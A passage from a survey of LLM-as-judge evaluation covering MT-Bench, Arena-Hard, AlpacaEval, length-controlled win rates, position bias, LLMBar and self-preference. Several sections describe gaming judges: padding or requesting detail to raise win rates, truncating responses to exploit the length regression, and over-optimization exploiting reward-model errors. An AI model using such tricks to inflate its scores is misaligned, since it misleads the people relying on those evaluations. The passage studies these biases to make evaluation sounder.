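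In such cases a judge can agree with people even if it is poor at telling good responses from bad ones. If people preferred GPT-4's response to LLaMA's 95% of the time, a judge that recognized GPT-4 by its style and always chose it would agree with them 95% of the time without weighing the content of the responses. The 50% baseline does not correct for this because it assumes a judge that picks at random.

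The 81% agreement between humans is also an average over easy and difficult pairs, and people presumably agree less often on the difficult ones. The breakdown by pair covers only GPT-4's agreement with humans, so there is no human figure to compare with the 70%. We therefore can't tell from the published averages whether GPT-4 was as good as a person on close pairs.

Close pairs matter most for preference labels because, in the usual RLHF procedure, one model writes all the responses to a prompt, so they tend to be similar in quality. For preference labels, then, 70% is a better guide than 85% to GPT-4's agreement with people. It corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement of 0.40 and is slightly below the agreement among OpenAI's labelers, who judged different material.

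The study therefore provides some support for the threshold explanation. Its support is stronger than G-Eval's because it used chat responses and measured human-human agreement on the same questions. When judging responses from a mixed set of models, GPT-4 had reached the level of a graduate student. It remained unclear whether GPT-4 had also reached that level for the kind of comparison that produces training data.

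### Raters who read GPT-4's reasons

When GPT-4 and a human rater disagree, GPT-4 is not necessarily wrong. MT-Bench raters whose vote differed from GPT-4's verdict saw its explanation and chose one of three responses: the explanation was reasonable but they kept their choice, it was reasonable and they wanted to change their choice, or the judgment was wrong. Raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. That leaves 41% of cases in which they found it reasonable but kept their vote, and 25% in which they rejected it.

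Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better. A rater comparing two long responses can miss an error or fail to notice that one response ignores part of the instruction. In the paper's example, the user asks for headlines about bio-energy that also address its ethical dilemmas. According to GPT-4's explanation, one set of headlines never mentions ethics. Anyone can check this, and a rater who changes their vote after checking has corrected a mistake.

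But the same result would appear if the explanations were merely persuasive. Calling an argument reasonable is a weak endorsement, and most of the raters who did so still disagreed with its conclusion. GPT-4 writes fluently and confidently, and the paper includes explanations in which it approves of wrong arithmetic. The raters saw only arguments against their own choice. A control group could have read equally fluent arguments for responses that both they and GPT-4 had rejected. If a third of that group had also changed their votes, the 34% would measure persuasion. Without such a group, the safest conclusion is that many disagreements were over responses where a rater could accept either verdict.

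### From single votes to model rankings

In June 2023 LMSYS added MT-Bench scores to its public leaderboard, next to ratings calculated from 42,000 Arena votes. GPT-4 assigned the MT-Bench scores by grading single answers. For the twenty models with both numbers, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97. This is much closer than the agreement on individual votes would suggest, because averaging reduces random error and the models differed widely. The more consequential differences were at the top, where GPT-3.5 came second on MT-Bench with 7.94 points, ahead of two versions of Claude with 7.90 and 7.85, but Arena visitors ranked both versions of Claude above it.

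As models improved, more of them bunched together in this way. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced a replacement, Arena-Hard, and a stricter way to test a benchmark. The test uses confidence intervals, which show how much a model's score might change with a different sample of prompts. A benchmark separates two models if their intervals do not overlap. The benchmark's agreement score is an average over every pair of models that Arena votes separate. A pair counts +1 if the benchmark separates it in the same order, −1 if in the opposite order, and 0 if it cannot separate it.

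| Benchmark (20 leading models, April 2024) | Spearman correlation with Arena ranking | Pairs separated | Agreement score | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 91.3% | 22.6% | 26.1% | $10 |
| Arena-Hard | 94.1% | 87.4% | 89.1% | $25 |

The two benchmarks look nearly equal by Spearman correlation, but MT-Bench could separate only about 43 of the 190 pairs. Arena votes separated about 163 pairs, and an agreement score of 26.1% amounts to roughly 43 of those. MT-Bench must therefore have put nearly all the pairs it could separate in the right order, so it had become more uninformative than wrong. In the Arena-Hard paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues point out that developers often need to compare models of similar quality, such as two versions from the same training run. A correlation over a wide range of models is little help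 for that.

Arena-Hard improved on MT-Bench mainly through its prompts. Li and colleagues sorted 200,000 questions from Arena visitors into more than 4,000 topics and had language models rate the questions on seven criteria, such as specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. They then drew 500 prompts from the highest-rated topics. They checked GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of the prompts against other language models instead of people, treating the majority vote of three models as the correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo matched it 85.6% of the time.

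To evaluate a model, GPT-4-Turbo first writes its own answer to a prompt, then compares the model's response with one from an older version of GPT-4. It chooses among five verdicts, from much better to much worse, and judges each pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these into a score.

The 89.1% measures agreement on the order of whole models, while the 85% and 87% from 2023 measure agreement on single pairs of responses. The score fell to 66.7% when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. LMSYS found Claude more lenient, especially with small mistakes in code and mathematics that made the final answer wrong. Claude models gained between 11 and 17 points when Claude was the judge, but two unrelated open models gained 22 points or more, so favouritism alone cannot explain the differences.

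The larger number of prompts does not remove systematic errors. When LMSYS told GPT-3.5 to explain things in as much detail as possible, its win rate rose from 23% to 30% with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and from 28% to 41% with Claude. Some of the added detail may have been useful to readers, but a developer could raise a model's score by changing a single instruction.

### GPT-4.1 against website votes in 2025

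A later comparison with website votes found much lower agreement. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, had GPT-4.1 judge 5,103 single-turn comparisons from Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. They used GPT-4.1 as a baseline for their main method, which counts the facts in each response.

Visitors had picked a winner in 3,475 of the comparisons. GPT-4.1 chose the same winner in 2,298 of them and the other response in 1,102. Excluding the few it called ties, it agreed with the visitors 68% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena two years earlier. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.35, less than half the earlier 0.74.

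Including ties lowered agreement further. Visitors called 20.5% of the comparisons a tie and rated both responses bad in another 11.4%, while GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% a tie. If "both bad" votes are counted as ties, the published numbers imply that GPT-4.1 and the visitors agreed on about 48% of all comparisons, compared with 64% for GPT-4 in 2023.

An agreement figure for one set of comparisons does not transfer to another, and these two tests differ in several ways, so the lower figure does not show that judges had become less reliable. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 each pair only once, in random order, so they had no second verdict with which to identify contradictions and count them as ties. Many questions concerned recent events, but the judge saw only the question and the two responses and had no knowledge of anything after June 2024. Almost 40% of the questions were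 not in English, and some were very vague, such as the single word "Potatoes". The systems, which included search versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity's models, were probably also closer in quality than GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. The 68% agreement is close to the 70% that GPT-4 reached on the most evenly matched pairs in 2023.

### A borrowed yardstick

Researchers have nevertheless continued to use the MT-Bench figures as a general standard. In *MindTailor*, Han, Cho and Bak (2026) present a system that writes supportive replies to Reddit users who describe emotional distress. Their main judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with people on 64% of comparisons when ties were included and 74% when they were excluded. They compare these results with the 63% and 81% from Zheng and colleagues, and conclude that the judge matches the first figure and falls slightly short of the second.

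The 63% and 81% agreement rates come from graduate students comparing responses about travel, algebra and economics, so they don't measure how often two people would agree about which reply is more comforting. A judge that agrees with people 74% of the time is poor if two people would agree 90% of the time, but as good as a person if they would agree 70% of the time.

Han and colleagues also compare the agreement between their judges, 82% to 91%, with the 81% for humans. This is a different quantity, because judges can agree with each other and still be wrong in the same way. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) documents such a case with analyses of European Court of Human Rights decisions. For comprehensiveness, three judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for three human annotators. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average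 human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. Averaging three people who barely agree gives a noisy target, which lowers any judge's correlation. Still, the judges' consistency came from something they shared with each other but not with the annotators.

Human agreement on the judge's task can be measured with few labels. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether a chatbot's response violates a given rule. Six people labelled 30 responses each, with each pair given the same 30. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The margin of error is wide because there were only 90 human-human comparisons, but both agreement rates come from the same responses and rules.

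## Agreement with paid crowd workers: AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval

MT-Bench left open whether GPT-4 was as good as a person at comparing responses of similar quality. Dubois and colleagues had published some evidence on this a few weeks earlier, in May 2023, with AlpacaFarm, a Stanford simulator for researchers who study how models learn from preference labels. Language models supply the labels, both for training a model and for evaluating the result, and a researcher pays for human labels only once a method looks promising. The aim was to predict which training methods would work best with human labels, not to train a good model on AI labels.

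### A simulated pool of crowd workers

AlpacaFarm had to imitate workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks. Dubois and colleagues started with 34 workers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time on a test of 25 comparisons. For each instruction, a worker saw two responses and marked one as better or slightly better, with no option for a tie. About 18% of the choices were "slightly better", and the researchers treated these like any other preference.

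They later dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, far less than the others did. Someone clicking at random would agree about as often, so the decision was reasonable, but it made the human standard depend slightly on GPT-4.

Crowd workers disagree with one another, and the same worker can be inconsistent. AlpacaFarm imitates the disagreement between workers with a pool of 13 simulated annotators. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use text-davinci-003. Their prompts differ in format, in the number of worked examples and in how many comparisons the model judges at once. One GPT-4 annotator is prompted to prefer long responses, and another to prefer short ones.

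To imitate inconsistency, AlpacaFarm replaces half of the verdicts with coin tosses when it produces training data. Half of the tosses match the original verdict, so this flips 25% of the labels.

### Why the labels needed noise

A single GPT-4 prompt was simpler than the pool, and the best one agreed with the crowd workers slightly more often (68% of the time, compared with 65%), but single prompts were misleading about what happens in training. Dubois and colleagues trained models on labels from crowd workers, from the noisy pool and from one GPT-4 prompt. They then had each model judged by the same kind of rater that had labelled its training data, but left out the random flips when the pool was the judge.

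With human labels, optimizing harder for the reward model's scores raised the win rate at first and then lowered it. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same over-optimization in summarization. Labels from the noisy pool also produced this rise and fall. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate kept rising, so a researcher would have concluded that much heavier optimization was safe.

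Dubois and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. They measured how often one verdict differed from the majority of three verdicts from the same source. The rate was 35% for the crowd workers, 26% for the pool, 43% for the pool with flipped labels and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. Inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate, and heavy optimization then exploits its errors. In a follow-up test, the flipped labels mattered more than the variety of annotators. Without flipped labels, even the pool of 13 led to no over-optimization.

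Dubois and colleagues chose 25% because it was the lowest of the three rates they tried (17.5%, 25% and 35%) that reproduced the fall in win rates, so it is not an estimate of how often crowd workers make mistakes. The experiment doesn't show that models can safely be optimized against GPT-4's labels, because GPT-4 also judged the models trained on those labels and would have favored responses that shared its biases.

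### Agreement on single comparisons and on rankings

Without flipped labels, the pool agreed with the majority vote of three crowd workers 65% of the time, while a fourth crowd worker agreed with that majority 66% of the time. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers the pool's agreement to about 58%, since 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35% = 57.5%. Dubois and colleagues argue that the labels still represent the same preferences after flipping, because random errors favour neither response.

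The main test compared the full simulation, in which the simulator supplied both the training labels and the evaluation, with the full human procedure, in which crowd workers did both. The two resulting model rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. That figure includes models the group had not trained, such as GPT-4 and plain LLaMA, which were easy to place at the top and bottom. Without them the correlation was 0.94. The published win rates suggest that the lower figure is based on six models, with one neighbouring pair swapped between the rankings.

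The crowd workers and the simulator disagreed more about ChatGPT and a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model that the group had trained with reinforcement learning. Crowd workers gave the LLaMA model a 55.1% win rate against text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT 52.9%, while the simulator gave them 46.8% and 61.4%. The human result probably reflects length, because crowd workers preferred longer responses and the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its responses under 1,000 characters. The simulator may have favoured ChatGPT partly because four of its 13 simulated annotators used that model, and Dubois and colleagues report that simulated annotators preferred responses from their own underlying model.

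### AlpacaEval and the leave-one-out test

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), nearly the same group, released the evaluation part of AlpacaFarm separately as *AlpacaEval*. It has 805 instructions from five existing test sets, including the 80 Vicuna questions. The model under test responds to each instruction, and GPT-4 compares that response with one from text-davinci-003, with the two shown in random order. The model's score is its win rate. On the original leaderboard, GPT-4 scored 95.3%, ChatGPT 86.1% and Vicuna-13B 70.4%. AlpacaEval uses one GPT-4 prompt instead of AlpacaFarm's pool of 13 and doesn't flip any labels, since a leaderboard doesn't need to imitate human inconsistency.

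The project tests judges on about 650 comparisons, each labeled by four crowd workers. It holds out one label, checks whether that label matches the majority of the other three, repeats this for each of the four labels, and averages the results. This leave-one-out agreement is 65.7% for a single crowd worker and 69.2% when GPT-4's verdict replaces the held-out label.

A judge that always picks the majority answer has an advantage over individual people. The table shows the size of this advantage in the leave-one-out test by comparing a single worker with a hypothetical judge of this kind, which picks either response if the workers are evenly split.

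| Split of the four labels | Average worker | Judge that picks the popular response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 to 2 | 0% | 50% |

In an even split, holding out a vote for A leaves one vote for A and two for B, so the held-out vote always disagrees with the majority of the remaining votes. The imaginary judge agrees with that majority half the time. Given the workers' average of 65.7%, the judge would have scored between 83% and 94%, depending on how many comparisons had each kind of split. GPT-4's score of 69.2% is therefore much closer to an ordinary crowd worker's than to that of a perfect predictor of the majority.

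### Bias and variance

The project explains the result by splitting a rater's errors into bias and variance. Bias is how often the majority of a judge's four verdicts differs from the majority of the four human labels. Variance is how often a single verdict differs from the majority of three others from the same source. (Statisticians define both terms somewhat differently.)

| Rater | Agreement with the human majority | Bias | Variance |
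|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2% | 28.4% | 14.6% |
| One crowd worker | 65.7% | 0% by definition | 34.3% |

GPT-4's preferences differed from the crowd's in more than a quarter of the comparisons, but it applied them consistently. A single worker shares the crowd's preferences on average but often disagrees with the crowd on individual comparisons. Because GPT-4 was more consistent, it agreed with the crowd slightly more often than a single worker did, despite its bias.

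The human bias is zero only because the project treats the crowd's majority as the correct answer. If most workers prefer the longer of two responses, the longer one counts as correct, even if it contains a mistake that the workers missed. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, the crowd workers often favoured style over factual accuracy.

The two variance figures also measure different things. Four people labeled each comparison, so the human figure of 34.3% includes differences in taste as well as carelessness. GPT-4's four verdicts came from one model, at a setting that removes nearly all randomness, so most of its 14.6% must come from changes in the order of the responses.

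With about 650 comparisons, the margin of error can be about as large as the gap of 3.5 percentage points between GPT-4 and a worker. The developers also tried several prompts on the same data, which tends to make the best results look better than they would on new labels. One prompt reached 69.8%, but they chose a version that favoured long responses less often. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4 predicted crowd workers' preferences about as well as another crowd worker did.

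The evidence for AlpacaEval's rankings is thinner than it looks. GPT-4's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the human one, but this covers only nine models, and swapping two neighbouring pairs is enough to lower a perfect correlation to that level. The documentation calls the figure unreliable for this reason. A broader check with about 18,000 human labels found that GPT-4's win rates for 22 models had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with the human win rates. (Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.)

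### Why 69% and 85% do not conflict

The AlpacaEval figure seems much worse than the 85% from MT-Bench, but human agreement is lower by about the same amount.

| | MT-Bench, first turn | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Mostly graduate students | Screened crowd workers |
| Ties | Allowed, then left out of the calculation | Not allowed |
| Comparisons | Six models against one another | 22 models against text-davinci-003 |
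| Standard | One other rater | Majority of three others |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 69.2% |
| One human | 81% | 65.7% |

The treatment of ties can account for most of the gap. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade single answers on MT-Bench, GPT-4 and the human rater both picked a winner in only 739 of 1,280 first-turn comparisons. They agreed on 85% of those. AlpacaEval's crowd workers had to pick a winner every time, however similar the responses were. If coin tosses had decided the other 541 MT-Bench comparisons, agreement would have been

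$$\frac{739 \times 0.85 + 541 \times 0.5}{1280} \approx 70\%$$

which is almost the AlpacaEval figure. Real forced choices would probably agree somewhat more often than coin tosses, so other differences must matter too.

One difference from MT-Bench is the choice of models. Every AlpacaEval comparison set a model against text-davinci-003, which the researchers chose partly because it performed about as well as the models they trained. Of the 22 models compared with it, six came from OpenAI, one was plain LLaMA, and the other 15 were LLaMA models that the researchers had trained in various ways. Crowd workers gave the trained models with published results win rates between 38% and 55%. If each of the 22 models accounted for an equal share of the 650 comparisons, about 440 involved these trained LLaMA models. MT-Bench, in contrast, often set a commercial model against a much weaker open one.

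Comparing raters with a majority, by contrast, raises measured agreement. Suppose every worker has a 74% chance of picking the better response. One worker then agrees with another about 62% of the time, but with the majority of three others about 66% of the time, because the majority is right more often than one person. AlpacaEval's figures would probably have been even lower if it had compared raters with single workers.

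The effect of the raters is harder to isolate because no group judged both sets of responses. Graduate students may have read more carefully than crowd workers, who earned $0.25 per comparison.

*AlpacaEval* reports agreement figures for both GPT-4 and people on comparisons mostly between evenly matched models, which the MT-Bench results lacked. GPT-4 did as well as a crowd worker, which supports the threshold explanation. But a crowd worker is not a high standard on this material, where always choosing the longer response reached 62.2%. In the comparisons AlpacaFarm used for training, both responses came from the same LLaMA model, so they were probably even harder to tell apart than the responses in *AlpacaEval*'s 650 comparisons.

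### The length problem and its repair

When two responses differed clearly in length, the crowd workers chose the longer one 64% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 68% of the time. The developers didn't correct for GPT-4's preference for length at first, because people seemed to share it. Favouring longer responses even helped a judge match the crowd workers' choices.

The judges' preference for longer responses became a problem when developers started competing for places on the leaderboard. Tatsu Lab cautioned on its *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* that the judges might favour longer responses and models trained on the judge's own outputs. In January 2024 the project switched to AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and also writes the responses that each model's are compared with, but a model could still raise its score by writing more.

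Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what each win rate would be if the two responses had the same length. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. $\theta$ represents the model's quality, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $s$ is its typical size and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less. The last term accounts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the opponent. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all instructions with the length term set to zero.

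If an instruction is of average difficulty, the quality term is −0.4 and the length term is 0.6, the correction lowers the model's win probability from logistic(−0.4 + 0.6) = 55% to logistic(−0.4) = 40%. The model was favored only because its response was longer.

To test the correction, the researchers told models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Requested style | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
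|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| | No request | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| | Detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Concise | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| | No request | 15.7% | 25.3% |
| | Detailed | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Concise | 7.4% | 15.8% |
| | No request | 9.2% | 19.3% |
| | Detailed | 12.8% | 22.0% |

The correction removed most of what GPT-4 Turbo gained from being asked for detail, but Claude 2.1 still gained five percentage points, perhaps because some of the added detail was useful. The correction also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short responses, up 20 places on the leaderboard, as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The open models that lost most had gone through RLHF, as one would expect if their developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

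With the length correction, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07), and Arena visitors may have superficial preferences of their own. By design, the correction also ignores any benefit from length itself, even where a reader would want a fuller explanation.

Correcting for length with a regression can also create new ways to cheat. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only the good ones that were about as long as the opponent's. A simple version of the correction treated the short responses' poor quality as an effect of length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty to keep the estimated length effect small lowered the win rate to 12.2% and barely changed the results for models that weren't gaming the benchmark.

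### Ratings on five criteria: HELM Instruct

In *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), raters didn't just choose the better response, as in AlpacaEval, but scored each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. The raters were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and crowd workers from Mechanical Turk and from Scale, a data-labelling company. They judged four models' responses to instructions from seven sources. The study checks GPT-4 again, this time against new human ratings, but it isn't fully independent, because most of the instructions came from AlpacaEval and two of the study's authors had worked on AlpacaFarm.

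On individual responses, GPT-4's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.66 with those of the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.56 with those of the Scale workers. Claude's correlations were 0.50 and 0.48. Correlations across all pairs of raters ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, which puts GPT-4's 0.66 towards the top. When the researchers averaged the scores for each source of instructions, GPT-4's correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90. They concluded that GPT-4 was a decent substitute for human raters over hundreds of examples but less reliable on any single one.

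Agreement varied by criterion. Both models matched people best on harmlessness and completeness. The harmlessness result is some evidence on safety, which MT-Bench had largely left out. The models matched people less well on understandability, where they gave most responses full marks, and on conciseness, where they were stricter than the crowd workers. A judge that favours long responses in a general comparison can therefore still penalize them when asked to rate conciseness. The human raters had an advantage in this study because they received guidelines and graded examples, which the models were not given, to save money.

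### AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use AlpacaEval to test methods of training on preference labels. *SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes a variant of DPO and reports raw and length-controlled win rates on the 805 instructions. *Metric Match* (2026) cites the length correction as an example of adjusting benchmarks for known biases in judges.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls judges' preference for longer responses a persistent issue despite the length correction. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this preference varies between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not work for another's.

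AlpacaEval has also become worse at ranking leading models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking of 23 models. AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation was 0.761, and the length-controlled version did no better, at 0.746. All the benchmarks' correlations had fallen since their release, but AlpacaEval's fall was among the largest. A GPT-4o judge reached 0.911, so AlpacaEval's older judge or its instructions may be the cause. According to the project's documentation, the instructions may not represent advanced uses, which probably makes the best closed models seem closer to open models than they are.

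## Controlled tests of what sways a judge

Controlled tests look for why a judge prefers one response to another, which agreement rates do not show. Each test changes one feature that should not matter, such as the order of the two responses, their length or who wrote them. If the verdict changes too, that feature influenced the judge.

A judge can fail such tests and still agree with people most of the time, because irrelevant features mostly affect its verdict when the responses are similar in quality. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of clear cases but always picks the first response in close ones. If 70 of 100 comparisons are clear, it will agree with people on about 66.5 of those and, by chance, on about 15 of the other 30. That makes about 81.5 agreements, even though content played no part in 30 of the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts depended more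 on the order of the responses when the models were closer in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 98.8% of questions when it compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, 73.8% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Vicuna-13B, and 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1.

### The order of the responses

In a harder test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn MT-Bench questions twice. Three judges then compared each pair of answers in both orders, with instructions to ignore the order.

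| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0% |

Claude's inconsistency came partly from the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude gave the same verdict in both answer orders in 56.2% of cases.

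The sample was small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and even a person could not always tell the two answers apart. But because both answers came from one model, the test resembles the labelling of RLHF training data more closely than a comparison between GPT-4 and LLaMA does.

A more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people on MT-Bench stayed about the same.

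*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2023) showed that anyone running a published comparison of two chat models could have chosen the winner by choosing whose responses came first. The test used the 80 Vicuna questions and LMSYS's original prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 51.3% of questions when its response came first and on 23.8% when it came second. ChatGPT as a judge favored the second response, and Vicuna's win rate was 2.5% when its response came first and 82.5% when it came second.

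GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts on 37 of the 80 questions in that comparison, but on only four when it compared Vicuna with the weaker Alpaca-13B. Wang and colleagues tried three remedies.

1. The judge explains its opinion before it gives scores. LMSYS's prompt had asked for the scores first, so the explanation could not influence them. The judge does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
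2. The judge sees the responses in both orders, and the researchers average again.
3. People label the 20% of questions on which the judge's verdicts vary most.

To find those questions, the researchers count how many of the six verdicts are wins, ties and losses for one model, and calculate the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of verdicts of type $v$. Six identical verdicts give an entropy of 0, three wins and three losses give 0.69, and two of each type give 1.10, the maximum.

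Three of the researchers also judged all 80 questions, and their majority vote served as the correct answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Kappa | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, scores first | 52.7% | 0.24 | $2.00 |
| GPT-4, explanation first | 56.5% | 0.29 | $2.00 |
| Average of three explanations | 58.7% | 0.30 | $3.19 |
| The same in both orders | 62.5% | 0.37 | $6.38 |
| With human labels for 20% of questions | 73.8% | 0.56 | $23.10 |
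| One person, on average | 71.7% | 0.54 | $30.00 |

The 73.8% is too high because the human labels came from the same majority vote that defined the correct answers, so the 16 questions people took over were automatically counted as right. GPT-4 alone got 50 of the 80 questions right, and the total rose to 59 with the human labels. GPT-4 must therefore have been right on seven of those 16 questions and on 43 of the other 64, or 67%. The entropy score did pick out difficult questions. The human figure is also too high, because each person's vote helped to decide the majority.

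Position bias is the easiest of these biases to manage. If a developer randomizes the order of the responses, neither model gains a systematic advantage, although individual labels remain unreliable. Changing the order doesn't reduce bias from length or style, because these are part of the response itself.

### Padded lists and wrong mathematics

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of length on 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the new version before the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in only two (8.7%).

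With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 28%. The researchers designed the padding to fool judges, but it was crude, and GPT-4 itself wrote it. A judge that detects literal repetition may still favour a response that is longer in a more natural way, as GPT-4 did in the AlpacaEval comparisons that led to length-controlled win rates.

GPT-4 also had trouble recognizing wrong answers. It judged pairs of responses by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten math questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and the researchers counted a failure whenever it called an incorrect answer correct.

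| Instructions to GPT-4 | Failures in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 14 |
| Solve the problem first, then judge | 6 |
| Judge with a reference answer in the prompt | 3 |

GPT-4 also wrote the reference answer, solving the problem without seeing the two responses, so its failures as a judge did not all come from a lack of mathematical ability. One problem was to count the integers that satisfy $|x + 5| < 10$. The answer is 19, the integers from −14 to 4. GPT-4 got this right when it worked alone. As a judge, even when instructed to solve the problem first, it repeated one response's miscount of 20 and marked the correct response wrong.

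Ten questions are too few to estimate how often GPT-4 made such mistakes in ordinary use, and the two models were weak enough at mathematics to give it many chances to accept a wrong answer. The reference answer helps only if the judge can solve the problem. Otherwise, the judge would compare both responses with its own wrong answer.

Swapping the order of the answers would not have revealed the problem, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict in both orders. Verdicts stayed the same after a swap 86% of the time on math and coding questions, compared with 36% on humanities questions.

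### LLMBar: polished responses that ignore the instruction

In much of the human preference data that researchers used to test judges, neither response is objectively better. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a test set of 419 pairs in which one response is objectively better because it follows the instruction and the other does not.

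The researchers took 100 pairs from existing preference data and edited or discarded any without a clearly better response. They designed the other 319 to mislead a judge. For the largest group, they matched each instruction with a similar one that called for a different answer. One response in the pair was a weak model's answer to the original instruction, and the other was a stronger model's or a person's answer to the similar one. The second response often reads better, but it doesn't follow the original instruction.

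Two of the researchers who had not written the pairs judged a sample of 80 pairs. They agreed with each other on 18 of the 20 ordinary pairs and 57 of the 60 misleading ones.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for the better response | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| With general rules, such as putting the instruction first | 95.5% | 80.8% |
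| With rules and an explanation before the verdict | 94.5% | 76.6% |
| With rules, self-written criteria and a reference answer | 96.0% | 82.8% |

GPT-4 did about as well as an expert on ordinary pairs. On misleading pairs, it chose the wrong response more than a quarter of the time with the plain prompt, and even with the best prompt its accuracy was about 12 percentage points below the experts' agreement rate.

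Asking the judge for an explanation first lowered accuracy in the study by Zeng and colleagues, although it had helped in the study by Wang and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-4's reasoning often leaned further towards the more polished response. Explaining first can lead a judge to look for evidence, but it can also lead it to justify a mistaken first impression.

The misleading pairs are weak evidence of how often GPT-4 errs in practice, because the researchers kept only those on which ChatGPT mostly chose wrongly. The filter also partly explains ChatGPT's low scores on the set. But if a judge rewards polish, training on its labels could make responses that are polished but miss the point more common.

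### A judge's preference for its own text

Testing whether a judge favours its own responses is difficult because those responses may be better. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that judges gave each model with those from human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers did not conclude whether the judges were biased towards themselves, since they could not rewrite a response in another model's style without changing its quality.

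The main controlled study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), uses news summaries instead of chat responses. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized 1,000 articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other two models and by people. A model's self-preference score is its average confidence that its own summary is better, with each pair shown in both orders, so 0.5 means no preference.

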